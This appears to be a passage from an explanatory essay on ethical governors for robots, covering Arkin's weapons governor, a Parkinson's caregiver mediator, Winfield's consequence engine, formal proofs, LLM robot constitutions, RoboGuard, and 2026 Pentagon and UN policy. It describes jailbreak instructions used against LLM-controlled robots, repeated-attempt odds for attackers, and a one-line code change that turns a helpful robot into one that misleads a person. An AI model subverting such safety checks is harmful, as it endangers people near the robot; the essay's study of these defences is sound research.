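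In the road case, the lawyers who supply the verdicts may disagree. Some would permit an attack on the fighters, while others would hold fire to spare any relatives among them. Training would reduce these verdicts to a single score, and the commander would never learn that the lawyers had disagreed.

The hybrid makes the fewest wrongful attacks, because both parts have to wrongly permit an attack before it happens. If each part did so in one case out of ten, and their errors were independent, the hybrid would do so in one case out of a hundred. But their errors would not be independent if both parts relied on one camera, since smoke could hide the graves from both. The hybrid also holds fire whenever either part does, so it would miss more lawful targets than either part alone, including the gunman and possibly the fighters preparing to attack. Soldiers under fire from that cemetery would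 ask their commander to switch the restrictions off.

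## How have ethical governors fared on other robots?

The structure of Arkin's governor is not specific to weapons. Arkin and colleagues expected the design to suit robots in homes and hospitals too, and his laboratory later built a version for clinical use. The Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a different kind of checking component, which predicts the results of each action before the robot moves. The clinical version and the Bristol component both ran on physical robots, which the 2009 prototype never did.

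### A robot between patient and caregiver

Parkinson's disease can weaken a patient's control of the facial muscles, so someone who is pleased or grateful may look blank. Caregivers misread the blank face, and the relationship suffers. Arkin's laboratory and Tufts University began a five-year project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, on a robot that would sit with the patient and caregiver and intervene when either person's dignity was at risk. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) describes the component that decides when the robot should intervene.

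They kept the military governor's evidence generator and blackboard. But that governor only has to permit or block a shot, whereas the mediator has to choose something to say or do. Shim and Arkin therefore replaced the constraints with if-then rules, and gave each rule an extra field for the response it triggers. They wrote six rules:

| Rule | What the robot tests | How it responds |
| --- | --- | --- |
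| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its usual level for a set time | "Let's calm down now", with a calming gesture |
| No foul language | The patient has used more than a set number of offensive words | The same |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, apart from remarks like "uh-huh" | The same |
| No withdrawing | The patient has been quiet for too long | Asks whether the patient feels bad, or tells a joke |
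| Stay in the session | The seat sensor has registered nobody for a set time | Asks the patient to come back |
| Keep everyone safe | The situation matches a risk coded in advance | Warns both people and asks them to stop |

To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average loudness over the first few minutes and adds a margin. If the average is 60 decibels and the margin is 15, a voice that stays above 75 for long enough counts as yelling. This adjusts for people who are naturally loud, but a patient who arrives shouting raises the average and would have to shout even louder to trigger the rule.

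If several rules apply at once, the robot follows an order of priority that puts safety first and takes account of an expert's advice. It also records which responses have failed, so that it doesn't keep repeating an ineffective remark.

Shim and Arkin took the rules from clinical guides, much as Arkin's team had taken theirs from the laws of war. Their main source on angry patients was a manual for treating substance abuse, so they also asked an occupational therapy expert on Parkinson's disease to review the rules. The expert wanted safety to take priority over everything else, the patient's diagnosis to count for more, and the robot to avoid blaming the patient. Shim and Arkin revised the system accordingly.

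Even so, the rules seem to focus on the wrong person. The project began with the problem of caregivers misreading patients, but five of the six rules concern only what the patient does. Arkin told Weng that the governor would respond if either person started to yell, yet the published formula tests only the patient's voice. If a caregiver talked over or mocked a patient, no rule would apply unless somebody had coded this as a risk.

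The rule about quiet patients has a similar problem, because Parkinson's disease often makes the voice softer. A patient speaking as loudly as he can might fall below the threshold, and the robot would then ask him in front of his caregiver whether he felt bad. The robot would be mistaking a symptom for an emotion, which is the mistake it is supposed to correct.

A second component, developed from the ethical adaptor, does attend to the caregiver. It estimates the patient's shame and the caregiver's empathy, instead of the running total of guilt that the military adaptor kept. Shim explains in *Intervening Ethical Governor* that the robot makes a subtle gesture when the caregiver shows too little empathy, and that the governor is for more extreme situations. Pettinati and Arkin (2018) continued this work in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* with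 a model that identifies problems in the relationship and chooses a response.

By 2017 the governor was running on a humanoid robot. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe testing it in four situations: yelling, silence, a patient getting up to leave, and a safety risk. In the safety test, the adviser asks the patient to take a medicine, and the robot warns that the patient has reacted badly to that medicine before.

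For the user study, Shim's team recorded the robot's interventions, showed the videos to people aged 60 or older, and asked them whether its responses were appropriate. Shim reports that the robot intervened at the right time and in the right way in the staged situations, and that the interviews gave the team feedback for improving the rules. Older people watching a video can judge whether a remark sounds rude, but their answers don't show how a patient would feel if a robot told him to calm down during his own treatment, or whether his relationship with his caregiver would improve. Arkin told Weng in February 2017 that the team hoped to work with Parkinson's patients in the final year of the grant.

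Mistakes by this robot usually do much less harm than a wrongful shot, so its designers can accept many false alarms. The warning about medicine is the exception, because a patient could be hurt if his allergy were missing from the records and the adviser had come to rely on the robot.

A later design involving Wagner, who had worked on the military project, is for a robot that helps older adults practise sorting pills. The robot has to decide whether it may give them false encouragement to keep them going. Because people disagree about which moral theory is correct, the design draws on cases from several ethical frameworks.

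### When doing nothing is harmful

Arkin's governor treats holding fire as the safe choice. That works for a weapon in most situations, but a robot that sees someone walking towards a hole can do harm by standing still. For such cases, Winfield, Blum and Liu built what they called a consequence engine (*Towards an Ethical Robot*, 2014). It simulates every action the robot could take next, along with the movements of anyone nearby, and gives each predicted outcome a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

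In their example, the robot and a person are both heading for the hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The engine then applies one rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses what is safest for itself. Otherwise, it chooses what is least dangerous for the person. Here it turns right and bumps into the person, because a slow collision is less dangerous for them than a fall.

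This rule needs no equivalent of Arkin's table because it never trades the person's safety against anything else. Any improvement for the person, however small, outweighs the destruction of the robot. This is much easier to agree on when the only other thing at stake is a machine.

The team tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One e-puck ran the engine and another played the person. The hole was an imaginary square, 60 centimetres wide, on the floor of a small arena. Only the robot with the engine received the hole's position, and the "person" drove straight towards it.

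The engine ran every half second and simulated each possible action 10 seconds ahead. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, or about 30 possible actions. With only one other robot, playing a person in danger, the robot succeeded in every run. It drove into the other robot's path, and the other robot's obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole. A real person looking at a phone might not swerve so reliably.

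The team then added a second "person", so that two robots headed for the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs, the results were:

| Number saved | Runs | Share of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

In his blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) attributes the 14 failures to what he calls dithering. The robot started towards one of the others, detected the danger to the second almost immediately, and changed course. It turned back and forth until it could reach neither, although there had been enough time to save one. Winfield deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between them, because he wanted to test a balanced dilemma and thought that ethicists, not engineers, should decide such a rule.

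I think leaving the rule out mattered, because almost any rule would have saved more than the robot did without one. The robot could have tossed a coin, as long as it then stuck to the result. A commenter on the post quoted a later Asimov novel in which robots do that when two harms are equal. The engine started afresh every half second and gave no weight to the rescue already under way. Arkin's governor also starts afresh with each proposal, which protects a man who surrenders at the last moment. Reconsidering helps when the facts have changed, but a rescue takes several seconds of sustained action.

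Some people object that such robots are safe but not ethical. Winfield, Michael and their co-authors reply that when a passer-by stops a child from walking into a hole, the act is both safe and moral. They think a robot, though it has no intentions of its own, carries out the good intentions of its designers. They also quote a philosopher's more modest view, that the robot is "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration". That view seems right, and it doesn't require the robot to understand anything about morality.

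### What a proof can guarantee

Thirty-three runs can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore used model checking, in which a computer explores every possible run of a program and checks whether a stated property always holds. They rewrote the consequence engine as a simpler program that filters the available actions. For each action a, let H(a) be the total severity of the outcomes predicted for people, and R(a) the total for the robot. The program does the following:

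1. Keep only the actions with the lowest H(a).
2. Among those, keep only the actions with the lowest R(a).
3. Let the robot choose from what is left, for example the action that takes it closest to its goal.

The team tested this filter separately from any robot or map. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a person falls into the hole, the robot falls in, a person collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four. The model checker covered them all and proved that the filter selects an action predicted to put a person in the hole only when all four actions are predicted to do so. The team proved similar results for the other outcomes. Englert and colleagues had recommended proofs of this kind.

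The proof covers only predicted outcomes. If the simulator doesn't include the hole, it predicts that nobody will fall, whatever the robot does, so a person can walk into the hole even though the filter works as proved. Likewise, a proof about Arkin's governor would not protect a hospital missing from its blackboard.

The team also put the engine in a simulated world, a grid of 25 squares with the hole in the centre and two people who might step towards it at any moment. They proved that neither the first person nor the second ever fell in if the robot had registered the danger and had a safe path to that person. Even so, the second person fell in with a probability of 71.9%.

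This happened because the robot began by moving to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal in one move. Nobody was in danger yet, so the engine allowed the move. When the second person approached the hole, it lay between him and the robot, which had no safe path to him. The grid was crude, so we can infer little about real robots from this probability. But the engine evaluates only one action at a time, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot foresee that a harmless move may leave the robot with only bad options later.

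A governor that checks only shots has the same limitation, because it doesn't examine the flight path that brings an aircraft to a position where every effective shot endangers a village. An engineer could make the governor simulate several moves ahead, but with 30 possible actions at each step, there are 900 sequences of two actions and 27,000 of three, far more than the e-puck's laptop could simulate in half a second.

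Other teams have verified similar systems. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes ETHAN, a program for unmanned aircraft in emergencies. A planner proposes several plans and labels each with the rules it would break, such as the rules of the air or the rule against hitting people. ETHAN ranks the plans, and its designers proved that it breaks a rule only if every alternative is worse. This proof also assumes that the planner's labels are correct. *Machine Ethics*, by Winfield and his co-authors, describes a robot by Selmer Bringsjord's group that guards a prisoner of war and must decide whether to respond to an attack with violence. Its logic of what is forbidden, permitted or obligatory can also be formally verified.

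None of these proofs shows that the designer chose good priorities. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a governor that ranks a robot's possible tasks by Asimov's laws, which the paper uses as a test case "despite their obvious shortcomings". A proof could show that a robot obeys these laws perfectly, but not that the laws are good.

### A single line of code

A proof also applies only to the program the engineers verified, and someone may change that program afterwards. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how small the change can be. In their experiment, two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, played a simple game. One stood in for a person who had to choose between two buttons on the floor without knowing which was correct. The other, her assistant, had the answer and could predict from her movements which button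 she was heading for.

They ran three versions of the assistant:

- The ethical assistant did nothing if the person was heading for the correct button. If she was heading for the wrong one, it waved its arms and pointed to the correct one.
- The competitive assistant ignored her and went to the correct button itself, sometimes blocking her way.
- The aggressive assistant pointed to the wrong button when she was about to get it right, and did nothing when she was about to get it wrong.

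The three programs differed in one line of code, which calculates how desirable each predicted outcome is. Vanderelst and Winfield turned the ethical assistant into the aggressive one essentially by putting a minus sign in front of that value. A robot needs information about what would hurt a person in order to protect her, and the same information allows it to hurt her. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that this risk raises "serious doubts" about building ethical decisions into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

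This argument applies best to robots that would otherwise be harmless. The assistant in the game could mislead the person effectively only because its designers had enabled it to predict her choices. An armed drone is already dangerous without a governor. Somebody who gains control of its software can make it attack civilians whether or not it has one. If he only deletes the governor, the army is back where it would have been without it. The main risk a governor adds is that people may trust a weapon more, and supervise it less, because they believe it has ethical limits.

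Vanderelst and Winfield were most worried about hackers, but they also considered manufacturers who secretly program a robot to exploit its users, and owners who change its settings. To prevent owners from doing this, they suggested that robots should have no adjustable ethics settings. This is not fully possible in Arkin's design, because commanders have to set the rules of engagement and the necessity scores for each mission.

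To protect the rules from hackers, they proposed encrypting them or having the robot check them with a secure server. If the check failed, the robot would keep running without its ethical component. That is a sensible default for a game assistant, which would then stop helping, but the wrong one for an armed robot, because the weapon would lose its only restraint. A failed check should disable the weapon instead.

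### Robots that take instructions in English

A carefully worded instruction may be enough to change the behaviour of a robot that runs on a language model, without access to its code. Such a robot also produces plans that nobody listed in advance, so its designers cannot write a rule for each one.

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published AutoRT, a robot system with what they called a robot constitution. This was a set of written rules included in the language model's instructions. The rules were partly based on Asimov's laws, and they told robots not to attempt tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped automatically if the force on their joints became too great, and a human supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight.

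Arkin's interpreter tests a formula, so the same evidence always gives the same answer. A language model following a constitution has to interpret a rule such as "do not handle sharp objects" and decide whether it covers a broken mug. This makes the rule far more flexible, since nobody needs to list broken mugs, but no one can prove that the model will apply it.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models recognise undesirable behaviour in situations generated partly from hospital reports of injuries. The team also had a model write constitutions from such data and amend rules that proved too crude. With the best constitution, verdicts matched human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or one written by people. The rules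 are readable, like those of a top-down system, but they come from examples.

At 84.3% agreement, about one verdict in six was wrong by the benchmark's standard. As with Delphi, the figure measures agreement with people, not the rate of unsafe actions. A robot in a kitchen mostly meets ordinary situations, so it might make fewer mistakes there than on a test full of hazards. But it would also have to recognise a hazard before it could apply any rule.

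RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), is much closer to Arkin's governor. It checks the plans of a robot controlled by a language model in three steps:

1. People write general safety rules in ordinary language, such as a ban on blocking emergency exits.
2. A second language model receives these rules and the robot's map of its surroundings, and turns them into formal constraints for that particular place. It never receives the user's instructions, so a user cannot talk it out of the rules.
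3. A conventional algorithm compares the robot's plan with the constraints, and changes the plan as little as possible to satisfy them.

If the map shows that door 3 is an emergency exit, for example, the second model might produce

□ ¬ parked_at(door 3)

The symbol □ means "always", so the constraint is that the robot must never park at door 3. The algorithm can enforce this formula as strictly as Arkin's interpreter enforced the ban on attacks near cultural landmarks.

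The team tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a real robot, using instructions designed to defeat the language model's own safety training. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from about 92% to below 3%, without reducing its performance on safe plans. Unlike the healthcare study and the 2009 demonstration, these tests provide direct evidence that a separate check can prevent most unsafe actions.

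A rate below 3% may still be too high if somebody can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 50 attempts would give an attacker a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but an owner would be wise to have the robot shut down after a few blocked plans.

RoboGuard's second step also partly addresses the problem of constraints that nobody thought to write, such as one for dams in Arkin's design. A language model given a general rule against endangering civilians and a map showing a dam might write the constraint itself. It might also write a wrong one, and a lawyer would have no chance to review it before the robot acted. Engineers could reduce this risk by having people approve the constraints whenever the robot enters a new area, if there is time.

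### Where the facts come from

Dennis and Fisher noted in 2018 that the published tests of ethical reasoning in machines either used very simple methods to establish the facts or supplied the facts directly. The governors described here differ a good deal in this respect:

| System | Who writes the rules | What supplies the facts | What a wrong fact can cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arkin's governor | His team, from treaties and rules of engagement | The simulated scenario, standing in for sensors and intelligence | An unlawful attack |
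| Healthcare governor | Shim and Arkin, from clinical guides | Microphones, a seat sensor and medical records | A tactless remark, or no warning about a dangerous drug |
| Consequence engine | Winfield's team | Overhead tracking cameras and a hole position entered by the team | A failed rescue, or an unnecessary collision |
| Robot constitution | Researchers, or a language model using injury reports | A model's interpretation of images and text | An attempt at a dangerous task |
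| RoboGuard | People write general rules and a language model makes them specific | The robot's map of its surroundings | No constraint for a hazard the map leaves out |

The e-puck experiments show how much help a robot can receive in a laboratory. Overhead cameras tracked each robot by its reflective markers. The simulator's model of the arena was fixed in advance, so the robot would not have accounted for a second hole added during a run.

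Dennis and Fisher suggest using a separate module to establish each kind of morally relevant fact, such as a risk to someone's safety or privacy, and one readable component to weigh the results. This would let engineers test and replace a faulty hazard detector without changing the rules. Simulation can predict a collision, but they point out that it is much less useful for telling whether a robot is interfering with someone's freedom to choose. For instance, a home robot might need to ask a smoker whether he knows the risks, and leave him alone if he does.

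## Did armed forces adopt the ethical governor?

Armed forces probably did not adopt the ethical governor, though the evidence is thin. After finishing the project, Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he didn't know whether the Defense Department meant to use his design. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he said. The grant was much smaller than his earlier ones from the department, and he suggested that this might reflect how enthusiastic the department was about the subject. Officials kept talking to him, so he still hoped for more work.

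The Pentagon's published rules for autonomous weapons don't require a governor or anything much like one. Arkin wanted a check inside the machine at the moment of firing, whereas the Pentagon relies mainly on the commander and on tests and reviews done long before. An army could still have borrowed parts of the design later without announcing it.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The central requirement of both *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that designers make sure the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force.

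The 2023 text requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It does not require the weapon itself to reason about law or morality. Lawyers review the weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. Engineers must test it in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it.

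The directive does place one requirement on the weapon itself, which must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask an operator. This resembles the kill zones in the 2009 simulation and is just as easy to program, because the weapon needs only a clock and its position. A short time limit also helps with the fuel convoy that stops mattering at noon, since the weapon may have stopped searching for targets by then. However, the directive sets no maximum time or area.

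Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. An approved weapon needs new approval if engineers substantially change its algorithms or targets.

Arkin's simulated drone would have needed both approvals. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous only if an operator has chosen the individual targets or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a general class, such as one model of tank. The drone had orders to attack any small convoy or group of enemy soldiers it found in the kill zones, so it would count as autonomous however good its governor was. This distinction could also help with Asaro's demand for a human decision in every case, because it offers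 one way to define a case.

Arkin's governor holds fire if any check fails. The directive instead calls for designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still completes its mission, and it explicitly rejects minimizing risk by never attacking. It gives no figure for an acceptable level.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews when military need is urgent. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which ran the drone campaign in Pakistan. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. According to CNAS (2023), an analysis from a Washington think tank, the phrase about human judgement has been central to the American position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant.

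If commanders are to make the ethical check, they need to be taught how. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes a program that the company Perceptronics Solutions designed with the US Military Academy at West Point. Cadets in a philosophy course decide how to use autonomous weapons alongside human teams in a tactical scenario. The software then gives their decisions an ethical score, using a Bayesian model, which updates its estimates as new information arrives. Arkin's responsibility advisor also instructed people before a mission, but it only made them acknowledge the rules. The West Point program evaluates the commander's decisions, while the governor evaluated the robot's proposed actions.

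### Measuring how hard a situation is

The senior reviewers need evidence about how a weapon behaves, and two successful simulations would not be enough. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for its Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values programme, or ASIMOV. The contractors are to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to operate in it. They don't build weapons or the software that controls them. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the intended users are the people who test military systems.

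The New Republic reported that the Pentagon planned to spend $5 million on this programme in 2024 and $22 million in 2025, a total of 90 times Arkin's grant for the governor. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. Asaro told the magazine that ethics "isn't quantitative", because people develop moral character over a lifetime of occasional bad decisions.

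Asaro's objection is stronger against a machine that is supposed to have a conscience than against a test, because testers can find out how often a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier without measuring its character.

One product of the programme appears to be a benchmark by Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*. Several of them work for Kitware, which holds an ASIMOV contract, or for Duality, whose simulator they used. Duality AI (2025) had announced that it was working with Kitware on the programme. The team started from the Pentagon's principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They broke these five principles down into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, and finally 135 things a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle.

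For each of these, a table converts the conditions of the test into a difficulty rating from 0 to 100. These are some of the values in their example, in which a drone has to recognise vehicles:

| Condition | Difficulty 10 | Difficulty 50 | Difficulty 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours from solar noon | 0 | 3.56 | 8 |
| Rain level | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Fog level | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Altitude | 500 m | 2,900 m | 6,000 m |

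The test's overall rating is the lowest of its four ratings. If the drone finds a vehicle in the thickest fog, but at noon, without rain and from 500 metres, the difficulty is only 10. A manufacturer therefore can't earn a high rating by making only one condition hard.

However, a system can get a higher score by failing an easy task, so a buyer who looked only at scores would prefer it to a system that passed everything. A system's score in a run is the lowest difficulty among the tasks it passed, and its failures lower a separate confidence figure. In the team's example, a system attempts tasks of difficulty 30, 80 and 50 in each of two runs. Passing them all would give it a score of 30 with 100% confidence. Instead, it fails the easiest task in the second run, so its score for that run is 50 and its average is 40, with 83% confidence.

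The governor depends on correct labels, so an army would learn a lot from knowing when fog or altitude stops its classifier from working, even if most people wouldn't call these ethical difficulties. The simulator can also replace the drone's own detections with perfect labels or deliberately degraded ones, so testers can find out whether a mistake came from the camera or from the reasoning. Arkin's published tests used only correct labels. Diller and colleagues can also generate thousands of variants of a scenario, about the number needed for a credible error rate. In their demonstration, however, the simulated drone only searches for objects such as a mobile radar and reports them, and doesn't have to decide whether to attack.

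In this kind of testing, a person still judges proportionality. According to *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), some ethical principles may have no satisfactory measure, and the commander should assess those before choosing a plan. Keller reported in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that ASIMOV was due to last 24 months, so the contracts DARPA announced in December 2024 should be close to their end.

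### A directive under revision

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine envisions a move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

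Monitoring an attack is a weaker check than starting one, because a person who has to start an attack can prevent it by doing nothing, while a person who monitors one has to notice a mistake and react in time. This would be hardest in fast fighting, which is the doctrine's main reason for considering complete autonomy.

In a memo in early June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive to account for AI's new capabilities and told national security agencies to adopt AI faster. AP reported that the memo acknowledged the need to maintain oversight of autonomous weapons. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, gives the deadline as 90 days, which ended in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*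 (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes plans for a new command that should begin operating by October 2027, but mentions no new directive. The Pentagon might have changed the policy without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

AP also reported that the AI company Anthropic tried to put the check in a contract, seeking assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use them in any way the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic sued after Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using its models and Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk.

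Congress may put some of the rules into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill spells out what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A governor like Arkin's would produce most of those records as a by-product. The draft would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check these weapons, although the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

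### Ten projects under review

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a report on 14 October 2026 on how far the Pentagon follows its own AI principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, summarises it. The office surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project, including tools that identify targets. A 2021 memo had required such projects to follow six tenets, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring.

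Most of the officials' teams had at least begun to apply the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, which may be a good sign because teams need to identify risks before they can reduce them.

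The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so ten cannot show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Those caveats apply less to the staffing figures. The division that helps teams learn the guidelines was allowed to employ ten people but had filled only three posts by February and, according to the report, was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed to address the understaffing but had not done so by 22 October. In a January speech, Hegseth had argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

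Arkin's governor would test every proposed shot even if the office that taught its principles had no staff, which is an advantage over a check that depends on people being employed to do it. But people would still have to write the governor's constraints and keep its maps up to date.

### Two more years in Geneva

A treaty would limit every army that joined it. For more than a decade, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots asked governments to spend one year negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

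The talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November with a weaker result. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the convention's 128 parties agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would bind them. Anews reported that a group of government experts will develop the text and recommend its legal status. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president explained that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

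The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked a stronger mandate. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that diplomats speaking to The Guardian accused the Russians of deliberately dragging out the talks, but said the Americans looked for a statement that everyone could accept. The United States did, however, want five years instead of two.

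The article also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement, and China, Iran and Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Germany's foreign ministry, however, said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol if all parties could agree on one, but did not rule out something weaker (Head Topics, *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*).

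The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once. It reminded governments that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

Arkin had supported a moratorium but not a permanent ban, and the Red Cross proposal would leave little room for his design. His simulated drone had orders to attack groups of soldiers, which the proposal's ban on targeting people would forbid however reliable the governor was. Attacks on tanks might remain legal under restrictions. Germany and France favour a much narrower ban, on weapons entirely outside human control, with regulation for the others. Their ban would probably not cover a drone whose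 operator can stop any shot from a console.

In September the experts adopted a set of draft elements to build on. According to RBC-Ukraine, the American and Russian delegations had by then removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. That check would have come at almost the same moment as the ethical governor's, but a person would have made it.
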